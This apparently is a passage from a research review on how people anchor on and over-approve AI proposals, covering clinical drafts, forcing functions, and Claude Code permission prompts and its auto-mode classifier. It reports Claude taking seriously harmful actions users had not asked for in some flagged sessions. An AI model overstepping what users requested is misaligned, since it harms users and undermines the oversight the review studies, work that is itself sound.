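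Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how physicians handle errors in AI drafts by giving 20 primary care physicians 18 draft patient portal messages to review, four of which had errors put in them. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

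In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted responses, some of which contained errors. On average, they missed the errors in about two-thirds of the flawed drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician fixed all four. Yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

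Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 65% missed the error in each draft, so at least 20% must have edited the draft without correcting the error. An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked a draft, which is a problem for any hospital that monitors its doctors by counting edits.

The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't measure leverage. A physician who doesn't know the current vaccine guidance would give outdated advice even without an AI draft. The blood clot and sick child cases are more worrying, because a doctor reading those messages without a draft would have had to think of a diagnosis. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, warns that a plausible AI suggestion can make clinicians less likely to consider alternatives. That would explain the two missed diagnoses, but confirming it would require an unaided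 group.

### Whether better drafts are easier to check

These experiments used older models. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared two newer systems' replies to 51 patient messages with drafts from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. They rated the newer replies higher and thought they would need less editing. The gains were largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness.

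That combination could make review harder. Doctors have more reason to rewrite a cold, incomplete draft than a warm, thorough one, and they may find a clinical error while rewriting. This is still a guess, because nobody has yet repeated Biro's test with both kinds of draft.

Careful checking can also use up the time that the draft was meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply. Doctors who find this out can save time by writing the reply themselves or by approving the draft after a quick look. The simulations allow only the second option. In early pilots, however, doctors used the drafts no more than 20% of the time on average, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*.

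### Radiologists who start from a draft report

Radiologists have done better with drafts than Biro's physicians did. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans, sometimes starting from a simulated AI draft and sometimes from a standard template. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the scans' original reports, and the researchers had it add one to three errors in half of the cases.

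The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 with AI drafts. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report in the 30 that began as drafts (about 8 in total) and 0.38 in the 29 that began as templates (about 11). If the errors are independent, the data are consistent with anything from 72% fewer errors with drafts to 75% more, so the study is far too small to show that drafts are safe.

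It does suggest that the readers caught many of the seeded errors. If half of the 30 drafts contained at least one, there were at least 15 seeded errors, and only about 8 errors, seeded or not, remained. Some seeded errors may have remained because the reviewer didn't consider them clinically significant. By comparison, the physicians in Biro's study missed two-thirds of the errors seeded in their drafts.

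Several features of the task could explain the difference. The radiologists had to read the scan in any case, so they had evidence that did not come from the draft. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false, which pointed them to any disease the AI had invented. It couldn't highlight a finding the draft had left out.

The comparison group also started from a draft, a standard template that describes a healthy patient line by line and is wrong whenever the scan shows disease. Acosta and colleagues therefore compared an AI draft with a cruder one that radiologists know not to trust and learn to overwrite. An error left over from either draft counts against that draft. The experiment can't show how either kind of draft affects a radiologist who would otherwise start from a blank page. Four of the seven researchers worked for a company that develops AI for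 radiology, and one of the four co-founded it.

Larger studies in working hospitals also found no loss of quality. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang and colleagues (2025) followed radiologists in a 12-hospital system and had colleagues review a sample of reports without knowing which had begun as AI drafts. Reports that began as AI drafts were finished faster and were no lower in clinical quality, according to HealthDay's summary, *Generative AI model for draft radiological reporting improves documentation efficiency* (2025). The researchers did not randomise who used the drafts.

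In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported on each patient's X-ray, one with an AI draft and one without. The reports written with drafts scored 4.36 for quality, compared with 4.12 for the others. A senior radiologist then revised the reports before the hospital used them, a second check that the physicians in Biro's study did not have.

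As with CORA, drafts can help on average even if approvers miss many of the AI's errors, so studies that don't deliberately put errors in the drafts don't show whether radiologists would catch a bad draft.

Human checking works well on some other drafted records. *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. A garbled word is visible on the page, and a clinician who was in the room knows what the patient said. Omissions are harder to find, according to the review. Knowing the right answer also protects approvers only if they compare the draft with it. Yang's participants knew exactly what the text should contain, and most of them still sent the wrong letter.

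Approvers may check drafts less carefully as they get used to a system. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes an experiment in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with AI-drafted reports. The share of drafts they approved without revision rose considerably over time, which the researchers interpreted as growing confidence. The radiologists may have learned that the drafts were good, or they may have started checking them less carefully. Planting the same errors in early and late drafts would distinguish these explanations.

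## Trials of measures meant to reduce anchoring

In the experiments so far, approvers often missed flaws in the AI's proposals, and warning them or letting them edit did little to help. Researchers have therefore also tried making approvers do more before accepting a proposal, telling them more about the AI, and having the AI criticise the approvers' own work instead of proposing anything.

A useful trial includes sound proposals as well as flawed ones, because an approver could avoid every wrong acceptance by rejecting everything. It also compares people who face the measure with people who don't. Even such a trial usually tests for overreliance and can't isolate anchoring, because all participants see the AI's proposal.

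### Steps that make people think first

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that makes people reason when they would otherwise go with their first impression. Examples include a checklist and a rule that a doctor must name a second possible diagnosis before accepting the first. Doctors and pilots used such steps long before AI.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in a 2021 experiment, *To Trust or to Think*. Steps such as delaying the AI's suggestion or making people ask for it reduced overreliance compared with interfaces that only explained the advice. But people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note.

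Delaying the suggestion or showing it only on request gives people time to form a view first, so both measures work partly like the person-first order. Later trials left the proposal on the screen and changed what people had to do before accepting it.

### A written reason for every decision

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested written reasons during a data science class at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a proposal for a data analysis that would help settle a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then produced eight suggestions for revising each proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another offered an irrelevant data source. A third misinterpreted possible results, and the fourth recommended putting the hypothesis after a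 long background section.

The researchers randomly assigned students to groups. One group of 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another group of 64 did the same but also had to write a short reason for every decision.

| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
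| Median decision time among the other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students who wrote reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and no fewer sound ones, a pattern very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). Fewer of them accepted every suggestion, but this result is less certain (p = 0.068).

A third group of 62 students used an interface like that of commercial writing assistants, with options to accept all, some or none of the suggestions. Because of a configuration error, students who chose "some" could then select only one suggestion, so the researchers analysed only the initial choice between all, some and none. In this group, 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of those who had to decide on each suggestion separately, so the extra clicks made no visible difference.

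Few students would have made the same mistakes unaided, so the rates at which they accepted flawed suggestions are probably close to the AI's leverage. Written reasons reduced that leverage by a little over a third.

The reasons added about 22 seconds per suggestion, judging by the students who did not accept every suggestion. At that rate, keeping one flawed suggestion out of a proposal took about three minutes. Half of the suggestions were flawed. If only one in 20 had been, and the reasons had worked equally well, it would have taken about half an hour.

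Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of spending longer on the decision. A request for reasons may also hint that something is wrong, but students didn't become more suspicious of the sound suggestions, as they should have if the hint alone explained the result.

Many of the reasons were weak. One student accepted the made-up theory because "extra evidence always nice". Of the students who rejected it, 24 said that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of those gave no other reason. Only 14 questioned whether the theory was true. Students who checked only whether a theory fit their argument could have accepted a fabricated one that supported it.

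### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions on plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They recruited 214 people through Prolific for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan of four to six steps and a draft based on it, which the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. Three of the plans had a deliberate error that carried over into the draft.

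Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, completed the step for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted the feedback as accurate if participants identified the error or, when there was none, didn't report one.

The 60 people in the control group just clicked "Proceed". A second group of 45 had to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in writing it. A what-if group of 50 had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. The remaining 59 answered both sets of questions.

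In Ghosh and colleagues' study, people who answered the assumptions question accepted flawed work less often than people who answered the what-if questions (p = 0.008), by roughly 19 percentage points if the acceptance rates were near 50%. Neither group differed significantly from the people who clicked "Proceed", so the assumptions question may have helped, the what-if questions may have done harm, or both. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively, which is a stronger claim than their tests support.

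An appendix seems to contradict even the narrower claim. Its accuracy estimates, adjusted for participants' traits and differences between the tasks, are lowest for the assumptions group.

| Step | Adjusted accuracy as printed | Accuracy if the printed figures are error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions question | 33% | 67% |
| Both sets of questions | 42% | 58% |
| "Proceed" button | 52% | 48% |
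| What-if questions | 58% | 42% |

The most likely explanation is that the researchers coded the outcome backwards, so the printed figures are error rates. Reversing them restores the order in the unadjusted data and removes two other oddities. In the printed figures, people did better on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, contrary to the unadjusted data, and people who scored higher for open-minded thinking did worse.

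If the figures are reversed, accuracy was 19 points higher with the assumptions question than with the "Proceed" button. But the appendix gives p-values of both 0.002 and 0.33 for that comparison, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the question improves accuracy.

The assumptions question did not detectably increase how much good work people rejected, and overall mental workload did not differ significantly between the groups. People rated the two sets of questions together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not produce better feedback than the assumptions question alone.

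The assumptions question also gave participants information, because they could choose from possible assumptions that GPT-4o had written for each step, whereas the what-if questions came from a fixed template. In a companion study with 12 people, one participant realised while answering the assumptions question that the AI had relied on information that wasn't in the source material. Simply listing the plan's assumptions might have helped as much as asking about them.

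### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Tao's students had to write a reason whatever they decided. Beck and colleagues, in their experiment on carbon emissions, required extra work only for rejections, and only from half of the participants. Everyone checked ten values that supposedly came from an AI. One half only had to mark a value as incorrect to reject it, while the other half also had to enter the correct value.

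Requiring people to supply the correct value when they rejected the AI's made them reject fewer values, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people without this requirement, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

Whether that is harmful depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its errors are. When an AI is nearly always right, discouraging objections can raise average accuracy, but it also lets through some of the errors the approver is there to catch. The management cases in *From Tool to Agent* had the same one-sided arrangement.

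Beck and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having one group of people judge the AI's values and another correct the values the first group rejects. Nobody in the first group would then save work by accepting an error.

In one trial, half of the participants had a chance to earn a £0.75 bonus for accuracy on top of a £1.95 fee. This made no meaningful difference. The bonus went only to the most accurate 10%, so many participants may have thought it was out of reach.

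Some errors were also hard to find however hard people tried. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they had to find by applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules were on the screen. The flawed currency plan in *Plan-Then-Execute* also broke a rule that participants had been taught.

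### Telling approvers more about the AI

Giving approvers information takes less of their time than a forcing function does, but it has often failed to reduce anchoring. Warnings did not stop slanted writing suggestions from shifting opinions, though the heatmaps in the mammography study may have reduced errors. All the students in Tao's study saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, and nearly a third of those who didn't have to write reasons still accepted everything.

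Beck and colleagues tested whether experiencing the AI's mistakes teaches people more than a general note does. The AI's first three values were all right for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. This made no meaningful difference to how participants handled the remaining seven values, which had the same mix of right and wrong for everyone.

That result is surprising if people follow an AI based on how accurate they think it is. But participants could check every value against a table, so they had less need to rely on the AI's record. Anyone who missed the first three errors would also have learned nothing from them.

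General attitudes towards AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. The sceptics among them missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values. The design favoured sceptics because four of the seven scored values were wrong. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same scepticism would have led people to reject many more correct values and far fewer wrong ones.

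Researchers have also begun testing nudges, cues that change how people approach a choice without removing any option. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests one on 72 AI-trained physicians, who judge six vignettes with help from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six contain deliberate errors. The other three are needed because a nudge that merely lowered trust in the AI would also make physicians reject its sound advice.

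### An AI that criticises instead of proposing

Another approach leaves the first attempt to the person. A critiquing system then points out problems in the person's partial or finished solution. A 2003 review from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, notes that such systems can work with limited knowledge, because they can detect a particular mistake without the knowledge needed to do the whole job. The review recommends them for open-ended work and for people who don't want to hand over a decision.

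Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a critic, an expert system that monitored users' reasoning for errors and gave feedback, with medical technologists identifying antibodies. Across four cases, the group using the critic had a much lower rate of misdiagnosis than a control group with no computer support (p < 0.000005).

One of the four cases was partly beyond the program's competence. Pilots and military planners had sometimes done worse when a program proposed a solution to such a case. The technologists with the critic did better than the control group even on this case, though the evidence is only a trend. Guerlain and colleagues argue that people who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning. A technologist who has just worked through a case can compare the program's objection with their own steps.

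The experiment shows that a critic was better than no help, but it can't show that a critic is better than a program that proposes answers, because no group used such a program. A direct comparison would need a third group that received the program's answer at the start.

In theory, a critic should have less power than a drafter. The approver in the earlier example, whose ideal plan was at 4, would start with that plan, so a critic couldn't rely on the effort of editing to keep the plan at 5.5. A critic could still push plans in one direction over time by objecting only to problems on one side.

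A language model may also criticise too little, as the system in Everett's trial did when it repeated physicians' own diagnoses. When a person is wrong, this agreement reassures them instead of pointing out the mistake.

The main drawback is that the person has to do the whole task before the software can help. This is acceptable when the goal is to avoid errors, as in antibody identification, but it removes the reason for asking an AI to write a first draft.

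### Several plans side by side

Layton and colleagues did not test their menu of routes in the experiment with the 30 pilots, but online shopping provides a distant comparison. Some recommendation software suggests a product, lets the shopper say what is wrong with it, and uses the answer to suggest another. *Interaction design guidelines on critiquing-based recommender systems*, which drew on three user trials, reports that people made more accurate decisions when the software suggested several products and let them respond to one of them than when it suggested only one. The benefit was greatest in the first round, and suggesting several products saved effort in later rounds.

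Shoppers can usually compare products on a few listed features, such as price and weight. Comparing two long plans takes much more work, and a single drafter may make the same mistake in both. The sepsis experiment, in which a list of options didn't improve physicians' decisions, is a closer test of how people approve plans.

### What doctors say about the time

Even a measure that works may take more time than approvers have. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) studied ophthalmologists who screen people with diabetes for eye damage at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark. Patients wait at the hospital for their results, and the doctor on duty has to finish each screening within an hour of receiving the images.

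An AI looks for two signs of damage, small bulges in the blood vessels and bleeding, and labels each image green, yellow or red. Doctors spent roughly 15 seconds on an image, but only about 5 when every image for a patient was green. Most of that time saving could be sensible if the AI were good at finding everything that mattered, but it can't detect other eye diseases. One doctor recalled a green label on an image that showed a large tumour.

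The researchers built a prototype that combined three measures against anchoring:

- It hid the AI's labels until the doctor had recorded a diagnosis.
- Doctors who found something abnormal had to write down their reasons before they saw the AI's assessment.
- If the doctor found nothing and the AI did find something, the software displayed the AI's finding so that the doctor could reconsider.

Six ophthalmologists tried the prototype and discussed it. The study recorded their opinions but did not measure whether their diagnoses improved. Three doubted that the measures could make their diagnoses more accurate. The other three expected better accuracy but slower work. One called the prototype "the optimal way to do it" for someone with unlimited time.

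The observed times suggest how much hiding the labels could slow the work. Each patient has ten images, so if doctors spent 15 seconds on each image instead of 5, a patient with only green labels would take 100 seconds longer. That adds an hour for every 36 such patients.

Doctors also objected that the written reasons would repeat what they already entered in the patient's record. Beck's experiment suggests a more serious problem. The prototype requires a written reason only when a doctor finds an abnormality, which could discourage tired doctors from reporting doubtful signs of disease.

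Four of the six doctors thought that seeing the AI's opposing view would do the most to keep them from missing something. It was also the least demanding measure, since it interrupted a doctor only when the AI had found something the doctor had not. But the doctor has to judge the images first, which is the time-consuming part.

### Approving a long plan

The plans in Ghosh's experiment had at most six steps, and Tao's students judged eight separate suggestions. A plan for moving a hospital to new software might have 60 steps. Writing a reason for each step would add 22 minutes at 22 seconds per reason, and the quality of the reasons would probably decline as the reviewer went on. Even with only eight suggestions, some of Tao's students gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed one.

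An organisation could ask for reasons only at steps that are expensive or hard to reverse. If the AI that drafted the plan chooses those steps, it also decides where the approver looks. The organisation could avoid this by setting a rule in advance, such as requiring a reason for any step that deletes data or spends more than a fixed amount.

Requiring written reasons also does little about omissions, because approvers don't have to explain why a step is missing. It might help more if approvers wrote something before seeing the AI's plan, and the critiquing studies suggest a way to do this. An approver could write a few lines on what the plan must achieve and must not do, then compare the AI's plan with them. This takes much less time than writing a full plan and gives the approver some basis for noticing a gap. It would need testing, since some Weasel users apparently gave up an option of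 their own after seeing the program's list. Keeping the approver's notes beside the plan until the final decision might help prevent this.

Beck's result about one-sided effort probably applies more strongly to long plans. Approving a plan takes one click however long it is, but changing step 12 may mean rewriting much of what follows. An AI could remove most of that work by revising the whole plan in response to a one-line objection, but this would help only approvers who had found something to object to. In Yang's experiment, correcting the substituted letter was just as easy, and most people sent it anyway.

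## What records of everyday use show

Most people in these trials used the AI for an hour or two and had little of their own at stake. Companies and hospitals keep records of people using AI in their ordinary work, which show how often people accept, edit or ignore the AI's proposals. These records can't be used to measure leverage because they don't show what the same people would have done alone. An approval rate is also weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked the proposals.

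Suppose an AI drafts 100 plans, 90 good and 10 bad. One manager reads every plan and rejects the bad ones. Another reads none of them and rejects one in ten at random, to avoid appearing to approve everything automatically.

| | Reads everything | Reads nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans approved | 90 of 90 | about 81 of 90 |
| Bad plans approved | 0 of 10 | about 9 of 10 |
| Approval rate | 90% | 90% |

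Nobody can tell these managers apart without knowing which plans were bad, which is why experimenters seed errors.

### Permission prompts and plans

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer, often stopping to ask permission first. Some of the most detailed records of how people respond to these requests come from Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code and so is studying its own product. Anthropic has acknowledged that the usage analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions rather than those of outside researchers.

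Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The company takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe and routine. Anthropic was also announcing a replacement for these prompts, so it had a reason to stress how badly they work.

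The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. The count therefore leaves out the most trusting users and many of the most routine commands. Leaving them out should raise the rejection rate, but it is still only 3%.

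Users may reject so many more plans than commands because an AI can easily misread what they want when it writes a plan, but hardly can when it asks to list the files in a folder. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for changes. And prompts to approve commands can arrive hundreds of times a day, which makes each one harder to take seriously.

Still, a 39% rejection rate suggests that people do not approve every plan that looks plausible. Most participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* did approve the flawed plans, but they were checking plans for tasks that the researchers had set. A developer knows what the request was meant to achieve and can compare the plan with that goal.

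Developers' own accounts support this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason for stepping in, cited by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

### One dangerous command

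Anthropic also ran an experiment that helps interpret the 97%. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

A developer working alone would hardly ever type such a command, so the 86% approval rate is close to a direct measure of leverage. It is poor evidence of anchoring, though, because someone who approves a command without reading it has made no judgment for the proposal to distort.

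The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The drop may reflect habit, but it may also reflect differences between testers, because each saw only one dangerous command and people who click fast reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be in their own work.

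Anthropic's replacement for the prompts is auto mode, a classifier that reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several of its subscriptions, so many developers no longer approve individual commands unless they choose to.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, Claude had taken a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

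### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

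Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the work but have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who turn off the prompts may also be stepping in because they have no other way to object. The company adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. The experienced group also leaves out people who disliked Claude Code and quit before reaching 750 sessions.

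Many interruptions happen for reasons other than a bad proposal. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of its stops, it was offering a choice between approaches. This gives the user a real decision, but Claude has proposed the options.

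Some of the growing trust is clearly reasonable, because people need to step in less when the work improves. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

A survey by Wu and colleagues, who are researchers outside the AI companies, is less reassuring. It asked developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the others (67%).

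There was also no sign that knowing about the dangers made developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with coding agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages are only rough.

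Approval isn't always final. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites Baumann and colleagues' analysis of 6,000 sessions, in which only 44% of agent-written code remained in the final commits, the versions developers saved to the project's history. Developers presumably discarded some of the rest after a second look, and the agents probably rewrote some of it.

### Drafts that clinicians leave unused

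Clinicians have been much less willing to accept AI suggestions. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system, where a language model drafted replies to patients' messages. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system improved the model's instructions. The model wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply, so staff had to look past many unnecessary drafts.

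*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* also found that clinicians at Stanford used an average of 20% of the drafts available to them. Use ranged from 11% among primary care nurses to 44% among primary care pharmacists. The 20% average counts each clinician equally, regardless of how many replies they sent. Across all replies for which a draft was available, clinicians used the draft about 14% of the time.

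*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 replies sent by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. They started from the AI draft in 58% of the replies, a higher share than in the American records, but only 43% of those replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. That is about a quarter of all replies, which is close to the American figures.

In one of the Dutch replies, a clinician overruled the draft on a medical point. A patient recovering from norovirus had asked about sending in a stool sample. The draft's advice was to wait until the virus had cleared, which could take up to three weeks. The clinician told the patient to wait four weeks and explained what further tests might follow if the result was high.

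These figures are good evidence that people don't accept everything an AI puts before them, but the unused drafts may still have influenced them. A doctor who reads a draft, dislikes it and opens a blank reply has still seen the AI's view of the case first. In the co-writing experiments, even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the AI's position.

The length of replies hints at such a pull. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, AI drafts are generally longer than the replies clinicians write. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* found that replies by physicians at the University of California San Diego became significantly longer once drafts were available. The physicians also spent more time reading and no less time replying. But the longer replies may simply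 be better.

Some physicians in San Diego disliked the drafts' "overly nice" tone, and some complained that the drafts recommended appointments too often. In Chen's experiment, by contrast, the drafts were less likely than doctors to tell patients to come in. Doctors can correct a slant they notice, at least when they have time.

### When clinicians keep the draft

Low use may be due more to the drafts than to the doctors. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, clinicians rated the quality of Epic's drafts 2.95 out of 5, compared with 4.27 and 4.39 for the two newer systems. But better models may not solve the whole problem, because clinicians differ in what they want to say. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) estimates that the best models it tested would cut clinicians' edits by only about a quarter.

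Doctors keep most of the text when AI drafts clinical notes from their consultations. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in 960 such notes and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 2% to 69% across physicians.

The doctor has to write a note after every visit, whereas many patient messages need no answer or only a line. A note is also easier to check, because the doctor was in the room. In a reply, the doctor has to decide what the patient should do next, and may find it quicker to start again than to correct a draft that recommends something else.

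### Messages that people regretted sending

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for people who delegate more than wording to Claude. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, again using Anthropic's data. One of their measures was "action distortion potential", their term for a user largely delegating actions or decisions that depend on personal values. A typical example is asking for a complete message to send to a partner.

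Only Claude models read the conversations. A small one first discarded those with little relevance, such as coding help, leaving about 110,000. A larger one then rated each of these from "none" to "severe". According to Anthropic's summary, one conversation in 6,000 had severe action distortion potential and about one in 113 had moderate potential.

Sharma and colleagues also used the larger model to check conversations rated moderate or severe for signs that the harm had happened. In the clearest cases, users had sent romantic interests or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". They found signs of such regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018% of conversations, about 270 of the 1.5 million.

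The true number could be much higher. The method detects regret only if the user expresses it in the same conversation, and most people who regret a text message have no reason to go back and tell the AI.

Some of the 270 cases may also be mislabelled. One person labelled 50 conversations to check the severity ratings, and the model matched that person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The researchers checked the label for actual harm on only a handful of examples. About 13,000 conversations had at least moderate action distortion potential. If the model wrongly flagged regret in 1% of them, that would produce 130 false cases, nearly half of the 270.

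Even a correct label shows only that someone sent the AI's words and regretted it, not that the AI influenced the decision to send them. People who write to a former partner without an AI's help often regret it too, and there was no group of them for comparison.

These users had mostly asked for what they got, with questions like "what should I say". Anthropic stresses that Claude was not pushing them in a particular direction and that they gave up the decision voluntarily. Anchoring could still have affected what they sent, but the records don't distinguish it from a wish to have someone else decide.

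Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average only where there were signs that the user had acted and regretted it. A developer who trained a model on ratings given at the time would therefore miss much of the harm. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues used a preference model, which scores responses during training, to pick the best of up to 32 responses. This made Claude neither more nor less likely to take over the user's decision.

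### Why people at work behave differently

Much of the gap between hospitals and laboratories exists because hospital doctors can ignore a draft and write their own reply. Physicians in the simulated message review had to deal with every draft, and they missed about two-thirds of the errors. If hospital doctors use a fifth of the drafts and catch errors no better, about 13% of the errors would reach patients. The real figure depends on which drafts they discard, and they probably discard clumsy drafts more readily than fluent ones with a hidden mistake.

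Higher stakes don't always come with closer review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, far longer than any participant in the experiments. That is enough time to learn where it goes wrong, but also to stop reading the approval prompts out of habit. The rise in interruptions is consistent with learning, though the testers' refusal rate fell, which fits habit. Developers could easily be doing both, watching the direction of the work while approving individual commands without reading them.

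Current models are also much better than those in most of the experiments, so people at work see fewer bad proposals. Sensible people should approve most proposals when nearly all of them are good, but doing so gives them less practice at rejecting bad ones. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had been approving ordinary commands, probably rightly, before the dangerous one appeared.
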